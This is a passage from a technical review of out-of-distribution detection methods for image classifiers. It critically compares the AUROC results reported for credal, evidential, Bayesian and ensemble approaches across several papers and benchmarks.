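Aldomà and colleagues conclude that a detector needs a model of the inputs as well as the labels. They propose the joint distribution

$$p(x, y \mid D) = p(x \mid D)\; p(y \mid x, D)$$

The first factor measures how plausible the input is under the training data $D$, which is called domain uncertainty. The second is the ordinary prediction. An image of a house number could therefore have a low joint probability even when the prediction is confident, because the image is implausible under $D$.

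Aldomà and colleagues illustrated the potential gain from adding input density by removing the most uncertain images from a mixture of CIFAR-10 images and house numbers, then measuring accuracy on the rest. MI gave the weakest results, and aleatoric uncertainty and the highest softmax probability did better. Adding the true input density improved the results substantially, but this is an upper bound because the true density would not be available in practice. They acknowledge that density models for images are hard to train and can assign higher likelihoods to OOD images than to ID images, and that a single joint score does not distinguish strange inputs from those that are merely hard to label.

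Li and colleagues doubt that even a perfect density model would solve OOD detection. In their example, ID values come from a Gaussian with mean 0 and OOD values from one with mean 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The true ID density is the same at −2 and 2, although 2 is far more likely to be OOD. Scoring by that density gives an AUROC of 0.86. A badly wrong model with its mean far below zero gives 0.92, because it scores larger values as more unusual. The best score depends on the ratio between the OOD and ID densities, and the training data only provide information about the ID density.

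They found the same conflict in ImageNet features, where a Gaussian density model got steadily better at OOD detection as its fit to the ID data was made worse. This is directly relevant to posterior networks and to the density-informed pseudo-counts of Carlotti and colleagues, since both convert an estimated density into evidence. A score based on that evidence can flag inputs in sparse regions that an ensemble would classify with confidence, but a more accurate density estimate does not necessarily improve detection.

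## Experiments by the authors of the new methods

Theory does not establish which score best separates out-of-distribution (OOD) images from in-distribution (ID) ones, so the newer classifiers have to be judged by experiment. The people who propose a method usually run the first experiments on it. Papers on four credal methods (the random-set network, the credal wrapper, credal deep ensembles and CreDRO) all report a higher AUROC for the credal method than for a deep ensemble. Kaizheng Wang and Fabio Cuzzolin co-wrote all four papers, so the results do not independently confirm one another.

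### Random-set networks against ensembles and BNNs

Manchingal and colleagues built all their classifiers on ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image network. They trained each one from random starting weights for 200 passes through the data, with the same batch size, learning-rate schedule and image augmentation. On ImageNet, they started every classifier from pretrained weights instead to save time.

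The baselines were a five-member deep ensemble, an epistemic neural network (ENN, a relative of the ensemble that needs less compute), a plain network and two Bayesian neural networks (BNNs). One BNN, LB-BNN, uses a form of Laplace approximation. The other, FSVI, approximates a posterior over the functions a network computes instead of its weights. Every score was an entropy, which for the random-set network (RS-NN) is the entropy of the pignistic probability. The comparison did not use mutual information (MI).

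For the networks trained on CIFAR-10, the OOD images were house numbers (SVHN) and the landscapes and streets of Intel Image. For those trained on MNIST digits, they were clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and Japanese characters (K-MNIST). For those trained on ImageNet, they came from ImageNet-O, a set of difficult images from other classes.

| Classifier | CIFAR-10 accuracy | AUROC, SVHN | Intel Image | Fashion-MNIST | K-MNIST | ImageNet-O |
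|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RS-NN | 93.5% | 0.949 | 0.974 | 0.939 | 0.968 | 0.604 |
| Deep ensemble | 92.7% | 0.938 | 0.943 | 0.923 | 0.958 | 0.554 |
| Plain network | 92.1% | 0.931 | 0.878 | 0.838 | 0.945 | 0.543 |
| ENN | 91.6% | 0.928 | 0.857 | 0.818 | 0.959 | 0.547 |
| LB-BNN | 90.0% | 0.881 | 0.822 | 0.897 | 0.956 | 0.411 |
| FSVI | 80.3% | 0.806 | 0.743 | 0.928 | 0.917 | 0.506 |

The RS-NN has the highest AUROC on all five OOD sets. Its AUROC is about 0.01 higher than the ensemble's on SVHN and K-MNIST and 0.03 higher on Intel Image. SVHN is not a very demanding test here, since even the plain network comes within 0.02 of the RS-NN. Training on CIFAR-10 took 113 minutes for the RS-NN and 427 for the ensemble.

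All four OOD sets for CIFAR-10 and MNIST are far from the training data. The one near-OOD result, an AUROC of 0.880 for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, is reported without a competing method's result for comparison. Manchingal and colleagues also fine-tuned a small BERT language model to classify news articles and then tested it on tweets. The random-set version reached 0.952 and the ordinary version 0.567, but that test did not include an ensemble either.

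### Accuracy as a confounder

The RS-NN was also the most accurate of the six classifiers on CIFAR-10, MNIST and ImageNet, and higher accuracy alone can raise AUROC. A less accurate classifier misclassifies more ID images, and a good uncertainty score should be high on many of those. In an OOD test, however, high scores on ID images lower AUROC.

Suppose an OOD image outscores a correctly classified ID image 97% of the time, and a misclassified one only half the time. With accuracy $a$, the AUROC is

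$$0.97\,a + 0.5\,(1-a)$$

This calculation gives 0.939 at RS-NN's accuracy of 93.5% and 0.877 at FSVI's 80.3%, even though the score treats each kind of image identically in both cases. The difference of 0.062 is a little under half the gap between RS-NN and FSVI on SVHN. For the ensemble, at 92.7% accuracy, the same calculation predicts a deficit to RS-NN of only 0.004, compared with an observed 0.011. The effect of accuracy is therefore large for the weak BNN and fairly small for the ensemble.

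Accuracy could also matter indirectly, because features that separate the training classes well may separate foreign images well too. The SVHN results are consistent with this, since the six classifiers rank in the same order by CIFAR-10 accuracy as by AUROC. The two rankings still match if we add two variants of the RS-NN from the paper's appendix. One chooses its sets of classes with a different algorithm and reaches 93.0% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.943. The other uses all 1,024 sets of classes and reaches 92.66% and 0.934, just below the ensemble on both measures (92.73% and 0.938).

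The Intel Image results are better evidence for random sets. The version with all 1,024 sets has an AUROC of 0.958, compared with 0.943 for the ensemble, and their accuracy is almost equal, so the training seems to help detection in some way other than by raising accuracy. Accuracy doesn't explain the MNIST results either. All the classifiers label about 99% of the digits correctly, and LB-BNN, the second most accurate, ranks fourth at detecting clothing images.

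### Untuned baselines and the choice of score

Manchingal and colleagues chose not to tune each competing method separately. They argue that tuning would not have guaranteed a fair comparison, because some methods normally start from pretrained weights and others train for longer. This is reasonable, but a shared training recipe can still suit some methods much better than others.

FSVI is the clearest example of a method that the experimental setup put at a disadvantage. Manchingal and colleagues noticed that its accuracy was unexpectedly low and tried to improve it by keeping the optimiser and the additional reference images that its developers recommend. They suggest that the method was optimised for the smaller ResNet-18 and for stronger augmentation. Pretrained weights might have improved it, but they considered using them unfair to the other classifiers. For their own RS-NN, they compared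 several values of the penalty weights and used those with the best test accuracy on CIFAR-10.

The training recipe may have lowered the deep ensemble's score too. In their experiments on the credal wrapper, Wang and colleagues trained five-member ResNet-50 ensembles on CIFAR-10 with a different recipe. Scored by entropy, those ensembles reached 0.948 on SVHN, almost the same as the RS-NN's 0.949. Changing the ensemble's recipe can therefore close the gap on that test, so I would put little weight on the RS-NN's SVHN lead.

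Unlike credal width, pignistic entropy cannot distinguish ignorance from ambiguity. Yet Manchingal and colleagues report only averages for the width, not its AUROC. They explain that width has a different meaning from the entropy or MI of other models. AUROC would still have allowed the comparison, because it does not depend on the scale of the scores.

On CIFAR-10, the average size of the credal set is 0.007 for in-distribution (ID) images, 0.260 for house numbers and 0.587 for Intel Image, which is encouraging. On ImageNet, the averages are 0.238 for ID images and 0.272 for ImageNet-O, with standard deviations of about 0.27, so the two groups overlap almost completely. These experiments support training a network on sets of classes more than they support using the size of the credal set to detect out-of-distribution images.

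### The credal wrapper on identical networks

The credal wrapper avoids the accuracy problem because it only reprocesses the predictions of an existing ensemble or BNN. Wang and colleagues scored the same ResNet-50 ensembles with and without the wrapper and averaged the results over 15 runs. They compared the ensembles' MI with the wrapper's entropy difference. They also compared the entropy of the ensembles' average prediction with the highest entropy in the wrapper's credal set, because total uncertainty is another common OOD score.

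In their paper on credal deep ensembles, Wang and colleagues report the same ensemble results for the four CIFAR pairs, so one table can show both methods. All entries are AUROC values.

| ID and OOD data | Ensemble, MI | Ensemble, entropy | Wrapper, entropy difference | Wrapper, highest entropy | Credal deep ensemble, entropy difference | Credal deep ensemble, highest entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
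| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 0.896 | 0.948 | 0.938 | 0.954 | 0.966 | 0.957 |
| CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | 0.869 | 0.888 | 0.888 | 0.893 | 0.881 | 0.890 |
| CIFAR-100, SVHN | 0.738 | 0.785 | 0.802 | 0.807 | 0.786 | 0.794 |
| CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | 0.788 | 0.808 | 0.810 | 0.815 | 0.825 | 0.835 |
| ImageNet, ImageNet-O | 0.650 | 0.502 | 0.662 | 0.549 | 0.678 | 0.676 |

The wrapper's entropy difference beats MI on every pair, by 0.02 to 0.06 on the CIFAR pairs. On ImageNet-O the gain is only 0.005, because MI's result there is 0.657 in the wrapper paper instead of 0.650. Since the networks are the same, the gains must come from the uncertainty score.

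But MI is a weak baseline in these tests. The ensemble's plain entropy, which needs no credal set, does better than the wrapper's entropy difference on SVHN with CIFAR-10 and equals it on Tiny ImageNet. The wrapper's total-uncertainty score still beats the ensemble's on all four CIFAR pairs, by 0.005 to 0.022. This improvement requires no extra training, but it is much smaller than the gain over MI.

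Wang and colleagues also applied the wrapper to two variational BNNs on smaller networks and reported improvements. They drew only five predictions per input from each BNN. They left BNNs out of the larger tests because training one on ResNet-50 exceeded the memory of their graphics card.

### Credal deep ensembles

Credal deep ensembles combine networks that output probability intervals directly, so their members must be trained separately from ordinary networks. Wang and colleagues trained 15 interval networks and 15 ordinary ones, then formed 15 ensembles of each kind by drawing five networks at a time. Any two ensembles of the same kind share one or two members on average, so the reported spread between runs probably understates the variation between independent ensembles.

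On SVHN with CIFAR-10, the credal deep ensemble's entropy difference does 0.070 better than the ordinary ensemble's mutual information and 0.018 better than its entropy. On Tiny ImageNet, it does slightly worse than the ordinary ensemble's entropy. Choosing the ordinary ensemble's better measure after seeing the results favours that ensemble. If both methods use their best measure on each dataset pair, including the generalized Hartley measure for the credal deep ensemble, the credal deep ensemble leads on all five pairs by 0.007 to 0.028.

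Differences in accuracy again complicate the comparison. On CIFAR-100, the credal deep ensemble classified about 79.6% of test images correctly and the ordinary ensemble 75.8%. With CIFAR-10, the credal ensemble's lead over the MI-scored ensemble on SVHN was larger for a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. The credal ensemble scored 0.886 and the MI-scored ensemble 0.777, but the credal ensemble's members had trained for 40 passes through the data instead of 25, and its accuracy was 3 percentage points higher. On ImageNet, the credal ensemble's members trained for five passes and the ordinary ensemble's for three. Wang and colleagues attribute that difference to the interval networks' new final layer, which needs more training.

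An additional test on SVHN included MC dropout and two variational BNNs. All networks in this test were trained on CIFAR-10 images at their original size of 32 by 32 pixels.

| Method | AUROC, epistemic score | AUROC, total uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Credal deep ensemble | 0.791 | 0.810 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.735 | 0.779 |
| MC dropout, rate 0.1 | 0.742 | 0.769 |
| MC dropout, rate 0.4 | 0.617 | 0.793 |
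| BNN, local reparameterisation | 0.703 | 0.734 |
| BNN, Flipout | 0.702 | 0.738 |

The credal deep ensemble ranks first under both scores, but MC dropout at a rate of 0.4 moves from last place to second when entropy replaces MI. The set-up can matter as much as the score. With images enlarged to 224 by 224 pixels and a different training schedule, the credal deep ensemble had an AUROC of 0.966 on the same pair of datasets, 0.175 higher than the 0.791 in this table. Only MC dropout at a rate of 0.4 trails the credal deep ensemble by that much in the table, and only under the epistemic score.

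Wang and colleagues also varied $\delta$, the fraction of each batch that trains the lower bounds. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.97 cut the average score on house numbers from 1.61 to 0.16 bits, while AUROC stayed between 0.974 and 0.980. The width of the intervals therefore depends heavily on $\delta$, although the ranking of the images barely changed.

### How the selection of ImageNet-O affects ResNet-50

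The ImageNet-O results need separate treatment because of how the dataset's images were selected. Manchingal and colleagues explain that its makers took images from outside the thousand ImageNet classes and kept those that a trained classifier assigned to one of the thousand with high confidence. That classifier was a ResNet-50, so entropy computed from a similar network should be low on these images.

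Every ImageNet classifier in the RS-NN comparison started from pretrained ResNet-50 weights, so they all share this handicap, though probably not equally. A network that stays close to the one used for filtering will repeat its confident mistakes, but a new output layer and a different loss may remove some of them. The RS-NN, with about 4,000 outputs for sets of classes, differs more from the filtering network than a plain ResNet-50 does.

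The results for credal deep ensembles fit this explanation. Wang and colleagues made their ordinary ensemble by retraining a pretrained ResNet-50 for three passes at a very low learning rate, which changes it little. Its entropy separated ImageNet-O from ImageNet no better than chance, at 0.502. The credal deep ensemble's highest entropy separated them better, at 0.676. This lead was 0.174, compared with at most 0.027 for the same two scores on the CIFAR pairs.

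MI was less affected, at about 0.65, perhaps because the filter selected for one network's confidence and not for agreement between several. This is higher than the RS-NN's 0.604, although the two numbers come from different experiments. The RS-NN's lead over an entropy-scored ensemble on ImageNet-O is therefore weak evidence that it would beat one scored by MI.

### CreDRO

CreDRO is the most recent of the four methods and was tested against the most other credal methods. Wang and colleagues used the code and training recipe of Löhr and colleagues to keep the comparison fair. They trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, in ensembles of up to 20 members, and averaged the results over three runs. The deep ensemble used MI, and the credal methods used the entropy difference.

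| OOD data | Deep ensemble, 20 members | CreDRO, 5 members | CreDRO, 20 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.948 | 0.966 | 0.974 |
| Places365 | 0.900 | 0.916 | 0.927 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.906 | 0.914 | 0.925 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.929 | 0.951 | 0.964 |
| ImageNet | 0.889 | 0.898 | 0.911 |

A CreDRO ensemble of five members outperforms an ordinary ensemble of 20 on every OOD set. CreDRO is also more accurate, at 96.4% compared with 95.7%, but under the earlier assumptions that difference would add only about 0.003 to AUROC. CreDRO's observed AUROC leads at 20 members range from 0.019 to 0.035.

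Only part of that lead comes from CreDRO's special training. On Places365 and CIFAR-100, the credal wrapper, credal ensembling, relative-likelihood ensembles and credal deep ensembles all scored between 0.912 and 0.918. So about half of CreDRO's advantage over the MI-scored ensemble is common to credal methods in general, and the training accounts for the remaining 0.01 or so. Unfortunately, the paper doesn't include an entropy-scored ensemble in this comparison, even though entropy did well in the wrapper experiments.

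A control experiment supports training on hard examples. Wang and colleagues randomly changed 10% of the training labels and compared CreDRO with a version that gave extra weight to randomly chosen examples instead of hard ones. CreDRO reached 0.922 on SVHN and the random version 0.887, even though the wrong labels might have hurt CreDRO more, since mislabelled examples are also hard.

In the same paper, the earlier credal deep ensembles produced such narrow intervals on CIFAR-100 that Wang and colleagues could not reliably compute the entropy difference for corrupted test images, so they left those results out.

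### The missing evidential comparison

None of these four papers uses an evidential classifier as a baseline. Wang and colleagues say they left them out of the credal deep ensemble experiments mainly because many Dirichlet methods need OOD images for training and their uncertainty is hard to interpret. However, neither the 2018 classifier of Sensoy and colleagues nor posterior networks need OOD images for training. A method whose uncertainty is hard to interpret can also still detect OOD inputs well, and the CIFAR-10 results of Shen and colleagues suggest that evidential networks would have been competitive.

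Wang and colleagues excluded the RS-NN from the CreDRO experiments because it requires a preliminary selection of class sets and converts the labels into beliefs, whereas the other methods in the comparison learn from the original labels. These papers provide no ranking of the RS-NN against CreDRO, or of any credal classifier against the evidential repairs of 2025 and 2026.

These experiments show that each credal method can outperform a deep ensemble in a setup its authors chose. The leads over ensembles scored by MI are consistent enough to take seriously, but they are often smaller than the changes from scoring the same ensemble by entropy or enlarging the images. They are therefore weak evidence about which method would do better in a setup someone else chose.

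## Benchmarks that run many methods under one protocol

Benchmarks test many methods with the same networks, data and random seeds, so the results depend less on the setup each method's inventors chose. Hofman and colleagues used their *probly* library to benchmark evidential, credal and Bayesian classifiers together. They note that earlier benchmarks, including the one most similar to theirs, by Mucsányi and colleagues, each covered only one way of representing uncertainty. The only exception they know of is Wang and colleagues' comparison of set-based and distribution-based scores.

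### The *probly* results

Hofman and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks from scratch on CIFAR-10 for 200 passes through the data. For ImageNet, they started from pretrained ResNet-50 weights and trained for 20 more passes. The ImageNet tests cover 23 methods besides the plain network, and the CIFAR-10 tests cover those and three more. Each result is an average over three runs.

Each method used the epistemic score from the paper that introduced it. This is mutual information (MI) for deep ensembles and Bayesian neural networks (BNNs), vacuity for the evidential classifiers, and the entropy difference for the ensemble-based credal methods. For CIFAR-10, the near-OOD images come from CIFAR-100, and the far-OOD images are MNIST digits, house numbers, textures and places. For ImageNet, the near-OOD sets are SSB-hard and NINCO, and the far-OOD sets are iNaturalist and textures. The table gives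 the AUROC for the methods most relevant here.

| Method | CIFAR-10, near-OOD | CIFAR-10, far-OOD | ImageNet, near-OOD | ImageNet, far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.872 | 0.912 | 0.777 | 0.779 |
| MC dropout | 0.838 | 0.894 | 0.773 | 0.780 |
| Variational BNN | 0.828 | 0.835 | 0.748 | 0.778 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.868 | 0.901 | 0.785 | 0.821 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.901 | 0.928 | 0.783 | 0.820 |
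| Evidential (2018 loss) | 0.861 | 0.890 | 0.735 | 0.743 |
| Posterior network | 0.837 | 0.887 | 0.547 | 0.564 |
| Credal wrapper | 0.918 | 0.952 | 0.800 | 0.828 |
| Credal ensembling | 0.918 | 0.951 | 0.800 | 0.825 |
| Relative-likelihood ensemble | 0.917 | 0.951 | 0.806 | 0.827 |
| Credal BNN | 0.872 | 0.898 | 0.800 | 0.823 |
| Credal-set network | 0.753 | 0.812 | 0.754 | 0.755 |
| Efficient credal prediction | 0.616 | 0.600 | 0.644 | 0.678 |

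The credal methods that use ensembles (the credal wrapper, credal ensembling and the relative-likelihood ensemble) are at the top of every column. The wrapper uses the same ten trained networks as the deep ensemble and beats it by 0.008 to 0.024. On far-OOD images for CIFAR-10, the wrapper puts 4.8% of the pairs of ID and OOD images in the wrong order, compared with 7.2% for the deep ensemble, so it makes a third fewer errors. On ImageNet, it makes only 8% fewer errors for near-OOD images and 4% fewer for far-OOD images.

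These leads are larger than the variation between runs, which is at most 0.003 for these methods. But all the ImageNet runs started from the same pretrained weights, so their spread probably understates how much the results would vary with independently trained networks.

The evidential classifier has a lower AUROC than the plain network in all four columns. It trails the deep ensemble by about 0.04 on CIFAR-10, and by 0.048 and 0.077 on ImageNet. Its results against Bayesian methods are mixed. On CIFAR-10, it does better than the variational BNN on both near-OOD and far-OOD images, and better than MC dropout on near-OOD images. On ImageNet, it does worse than both methods. The posterior network, the credal-set network and efficient credal prediction also have a lower AUROC than the plain network in all four columns. All of these methods rely on a single trained network.

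The Bayesian methods do not do well either. MC dropout beats the plain network only on far-OOD images for ImageNet, and only by 0.001. The variational BNN never beats the plain network. The Laplace approximation is slightly worse than the plain network on CIFAR-10 but matches the deep ensemble on ImageNet.

Temperature scaling divides all the logits of a trained network by one constant, fitted on held-out ID images. On ImageNet, it raised the plain network's AUROC to 0.788 for near-OOD images, above the deep ensemble's 0.783, and to 0.803 for far-OOD images. The benchmark does not report OOD results for the entropy of the ensemble's average prediction, which did better than MI in most of the earlier experiments by Wang and colleagues. Its results therefore support credal wrappers over ensembles scored by MI, but not over ensembles in general.

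### Ensembles of Bayesian networks

The credal BNN's AUROC is 0.052 higher than a single BNN's on near-OOD images for ImageNet. It combines ten BNNs trained with different priors, so the gain may come from having ten separately trained networks rather than from the credal set. Computing MI across the same ten BNNs would separate these explanations, but the benchmark does not include that control.

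The credal BNN's weaker results on CIFAR-10 may be due to its starting point. On ImageNet, Hofman and colleagues started all ten BNNs from pretrained weights, so they began close to a good solution. On CIFAR-10, they trained the networks from scratch, with much wider priors.

Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues (2025), in *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles*, tested whether an ensemble improves when its members become Bayesian. They trained each network 30 times on four datasets, including CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and combined the trained networks into ensembles of 2 to 20 members. They then fitted an approximate posterior around each member, using methods including a Laplace approximation of the last layer and SWAG, which fits a Gaussian to the weights a network passes through during further training.

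SWAG, the Bayesian version, lost its advantage on in-distribution data as the ensembles grew. The researchers ranked five approaches by the log probability they gave to the correct answers. Among single networks, SWAG had an average rank of 1.4 and the ordinary network 4.6. Among ten-member ensembles, the ordinary one had the best average rank, 2.2, and SWAG had fallen to 2.9.

Ensembles of BNNs did slightly better than ordinary ensembles on OOD metrics, but their in-distribution performance was often somewhat worse. They may therefore be a stronger baseline for OOD detection than the deep ensemble in the *probly* benchmark, but that benchmark does not compare them with the credal wrapper.

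### Settings that could change the ranking

Several people who wrote the *probly* benchmark also helped invent two of the methods it compares, the relative-likelihood ensemble and efficient credal prediction. One of them, Eyke Hüllermeier, also co-wrote the theoretical criticism of evidential training by Bengs and colleagues. These overlaps are a reason for caution, but the results show no obvious favouritism. The relative-likelihood ensemble leads in only one of the four columns, and efficient credal prediction is among the worst methods in the benchmark.

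The evidential classifier may have done worse on CIFAR-10 because its final penalty weight was 1.0, and Shen and colleagues had found that smaller weights gave better detection. The penalty weight explains the ImageNet result less well, since it was 0.01 there and the gap to the ensemble was larger.

Pretraining could also have affected the ImageNet results. The ensemble members started from weights that already worked well for their task, while the evidential and posterior networks had to adapt to a different loss in 20 passes. The posterior network also had to compress each image into 16 numbers and learn a separate density for each of the 1,000 classes. Its near-OOD AUROC of 0.547 is barely better than chance, so it is weak evidence of how well a successfully trained posterior network would detect unfamiliar images.

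These networks may also have been weaker classifiers. In the benchmark's selective-prediction test, which averages accuracy over all abstention rates, the plain network scored 0.927 on ImageNet, the evidential classifier 0.907 and the posterior network 0.879. Under the assumptions used earlier for random-set networks, losing two percentage points of accuracy lowers AUROC by only about 0.01. The evidential classifier's AUROC is about 0.04 below the plain network's, so lower accuracy probably explains only part of the gap.

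In the wider benchmark, the natural posterior network, a later version of the posterior network, had unusually low AUROCs for CIFAR-10, at 0.256 on near-OOD images and 0.220 on far-OOD images. It therefore usually ranked OOD images as more familiar than the test images. It was also the weakest method in selective prediction on CIFAR-10, at 0.888 when most others were near 0.99, which suggests that training went badly. But poor training may not be the whole explanation, because Shen and colleagues also found a reversed ranking on house numbers for a posterior network with a single density model, which is the natural posterior network's design.

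The sub-ensemble, whose members share all layers except the last, scored 0.50 on CIFAR-10, no better than random guessing. Ten linear output layers trained on the same features can easily converge to almost the same solution, which leaves almost no disagreement for MI to measure. This fits the view that detection with MI depends on networks that differ from one another.

The benchmark omits random-set networks and CreDRO, the credal ensemble trained on hard examples. It also omits the 2025 and 2026 fixes to evidential methods, so its negative result applies to the older evidential designs.

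### A second test of the credal methods

*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, by four of the *probly* authors, partly checks these results by comparing seven credal methods on CIFAR-10, again with ResNet-18 and three runs. Its results for the credal wrapper, credal ensembling, the credal BNN and the relative-likelihood ensemble are all within 0.006 of the *probly* averages. This agreement is reassuring, although both tests use mostly the same code.

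Efficient credal prediction's AUROC on CIFAR-100 rose from 0.616 in the *probly* benchmark to 0.859 in the later test, and its far-OOD average rose from 0.600 to 0.894. The method starts from one trained network and finds how far its logits can move before the relative likelihood falls below a threshold $\alpha$. The *probly* benchmark used $\alpha = 0.5$ and the later test used 0.95. Both papers cite the method's original experiments to justify their choice. If the threshold caused the increase, its effect on AUROC is larger than almost any difference between families of classifier in the first benchmark.

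| Method | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | House numbers | Places365 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credal wrapper | 0.918 | 0.912 | 0.971 | 0.920 |
| CreDRO | 0.918 | 0.911 | 0.972 | 0.920 |
| Relative-likelihood ensemble | 0.913 | 0.908 | 0.969 | 0.917 |
| Credal BNN | 0.867 | 0.866 | 0.892 | 0.872 |
| Efficient credal prediction | 0.859 | 0.857 | 0.911 | 0.871 |
| CreWare | 0.931 | 0.929 | 0.980 | 0.941 |

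CreDRO's lead over the other credal methods also disappeared. In its inventors' experiments, a 20-member CreDRO ensemble was about 0.01 ahead of them on CIFAR-100 and Places365. Here, a ten-member reimplementation tied with the credal wrapper on both datasets. The smaller ensemble may matter, but training on hard examples gave no visible benefit in this test.

The winner, CreWare, is the paper's own method, and it does not use an ensemble. It adds a credal set to a trained classifier in four steps:

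1. Compute the features of every training image and rescale them so that distances are comparable in all directions.
2. Find the 200 training images whose features are closest to those of the test image. Give each a weight between 0 and 1 that falls with distance.
3. Add up the weights for each class. The result is the evidence $e_k$ for class $k$, and the class's share of the total evidence $e$ is the estimate $\hat p_k$.
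4. Include every probability vector that explains this evidence almost as well as $\hat p$ does, and take the lowest and highest probability of each class.

With a relative-likelihood threshold $\alpha$, the fourth step accepts the vectors $p$ that satisfy

$$\mathrm{KL}(\hat p \,\|\, p) \le \frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{e}$$

Less evidence therefore gives a larger set. If all the nearby training images are trucks, $\hat p$ gives "truck" a probability of 1, and the lowest probability of "truck" in the set is $\alpha^{1/e}$. At $\alpha = 0.95$, this is 0.9995 for 100 units of evidence, 0.95 for one unit and 0.006 for a hundredth of a unit. An image far from all the training images gets a large set even when its few distant neighbours all belong to the same class.

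The comparison does not include a deep ensemble, but the *probly* results for the same architecture give a rough reference. The ensemble there reached 0.901 on CIFAR-100, 0.948 on house numbers and 0.897 on Places365 when scored by MI. CreWare is 0.03 to 0.04 higher on each dataset.

This is a promising result for a method that needs only one network. But CreWare, unlike ensembles, also uses how close the test image is to the stored training images. Without a comparison to a baseline that uses only the distance to the nearest neighbours, we can't tell whether the credal set contributes anything more to detection.

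### Detectors designed for OOD inputs

Several dedicated OOD detectors measure distance to the training data and do not try to estimate epistemic uncertainty. A nearest-neighbour detector measures how far the test image's features are from those of its nearest training images. A Mahalanobis detector fits a Gaussian to the features of each class and measures the distance to the closest class, scaled by the Gaussian's covariance. An energy-based detector instead computes its score from the logits.

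The *probly* results do not include these three detectors, but they do include deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU), a close relative of the Mahalanobis detector. DDU constrains the network during training so that distances between features better reflect distances between images. It then fits a Gaussian to the features of each class and flags images whose features have low density under these Gaussians.

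On CIFAR-10, DDU, which uses a single network with a density model, scored 0.899 on near-OOD images and 0.935 on far-OOD images. It did about as well as the deep ensemble of ten networks scored by MI, which reached 0.901 and 0.928, and beat the evidential classifier on both. On ImageNet, DDU's far-OOD result of 0.798 was better than the plain network's, but its near-OOD result of 0.681 was almost 0.10 below the plain network's. This fits the argument by Li and colleagues that unseen classes can share most of their features with the training classes, since near-OOD images are the most likely to share them.

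*Don't Collapse Your Features* (Ray, 2026) compared energy, nearest-neighbour and Mahalanobis detectors with evidential classifiers and ensembles. All the networks were ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10. The OOD images were house numbers, 50 classes from CIFAR-100 and random noise.

| Method | House numbers | CIFAR-100 subset | Noise | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network, highest softmax probability | 0.859 | 0.827 | 0.914 | 0.866 |
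| MC dropout, MI | 0.875 | 0.839 | 0.905 | 0.873 |
| Deep ensemble, variance of predictions | 0.877 | 0.878 | 0.893 | 0.883 |
| Evidential, vacuity | 0.843 | 0.795 | 0.937 | 0.858 |
| Energy | 0.838 | 0.855 | 0.948 | 0.880 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.850 | 0.849 | 0.991 | 0.897 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.607 | 0.575 | 0.856 | 0.679 |
| Ray's method (GOEN) | 0.937 | 0.908 | 1.000 | 0.948 |

The nearest-neighbour detector has a higher average than the deep ensemble only because it detects noise so well. The ensemble does better by almost 0.03 on both sets of real photographs. The evidential classifier is second to last on the CIFAR-100 subset, ahead of only the Mahalanobis detector, but it beats the ensemble on noise.

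These differences are hard to interpret because the networks were not equally accurate. The ensemble classified 95.3% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, the plain network 87.1% and the evidential network 82.0%. Averaging five networks rarely adds eight percentage points, so training of the plain network probably stopped too early. The energy, nearest-neighbour and Mahalanobis detectors all used that network. By the earlier calculation, the evidential classifier's lower accuracy alone would put its AUROC about 0.06 below the ensemble's. The observed gap is 0.03 on house numbers and 0.08 on the CIFAR-100 subset. The study therefore gives little evidence that vacuity itself is a worse score than the ensemble's.

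Ray's own method also uses Mahalanobis distance but scored 0.27 higher on average than the standard Mahalanobis detector. It takes features from an early and a late layer, scales them to the same length, and combines the distance with two other scores in a small network. Ray trained that network on noise and house numbers, though the test used different house-number images. Leaving out the house numbers hardly changed the results in a related version, so exposure to them does not explain the lead. The perfect score on noise is uninformative because the training included noise.

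The title refers to CenterLoss, a training term that pulls the features of each class together. Removing it raised the average AUROC from 0.937 to 0.948. This gain could easily be chance, because the comparison used one random seed and the version with CenterLoss had a standard deviation of 0.0085 across five seeds. The gap between the two Mahalanobis detectors is far too large to be chance, and it suggests that the choice of features matters more than the type of detector.

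### Contaminated test sets

A benchmark can treat every method equally and still measure the wrong thing if its OOD images contain familiar objects. Suppose a fraction $c$ of the supposed OOD images are really ID and get the same range of scores as other ID images. The measured AUROC is then

$$(1-c)\,A + 0.5\,c$$

where $A$ is the AUROC on the genuine OOD images. With 10% contamination, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.85 appears to have 0.815. A lead of 0.02 over another detector shrinks to 0.018. Contamination of this kind lowers all the results and makes methods look more alike, but it does not change their order.

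Real contamination can affect some scores more than others. A photograph labelled as an unseen class may also show an object from a known class, and a classifier may be uncertain because the picture contains several objects. A score that reacts to this ambiguity gets credit for detecting an OOD image, which gives it an advantage over scores that ignore the ambiguity and could change the ranking.

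NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects") is a hand-checked test set meant to address this problem. Its makers sorted the images into 64 categories so that researchers can see which kinds of unfamiliar object a detector misses. According to Hofman and colleagues, the makers also released 2,715 checked images from eleven older OOD test sets. The release also includes 17 sets of 400 synthetic images, each set designed to expose a particular weakness.

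SSB-hard, the other near-OOD set for ImageNet, has 49,000 images from a larger version of ImageNet. Its makers chose the classes that are easiest to confuse with the thousand training classes. An image labeled with an unseen class may still contain an object from a training class.

The deep ensemble had an AUROC of 0.849 on NINCO and 0.717 on SSB-hard. If the two sets were otherwise equally difficult, contamination would have to affect about 38% of SSB-hard to explain the gap. That seems too high, so most of the gap probably comes from the deliberate choice of confusable classes.

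The near-OOD average for ImageNet therefore combines two very different tests. The labels "near" and "far" are also a poor guide to difficulty for ImageNet. The ensemble scored higher on NINCO than on either far-OOD set (0.825 on textures and 0.815 on iNaturalist), and so did MC dropout, the variational BNN and the Laplace approximation.

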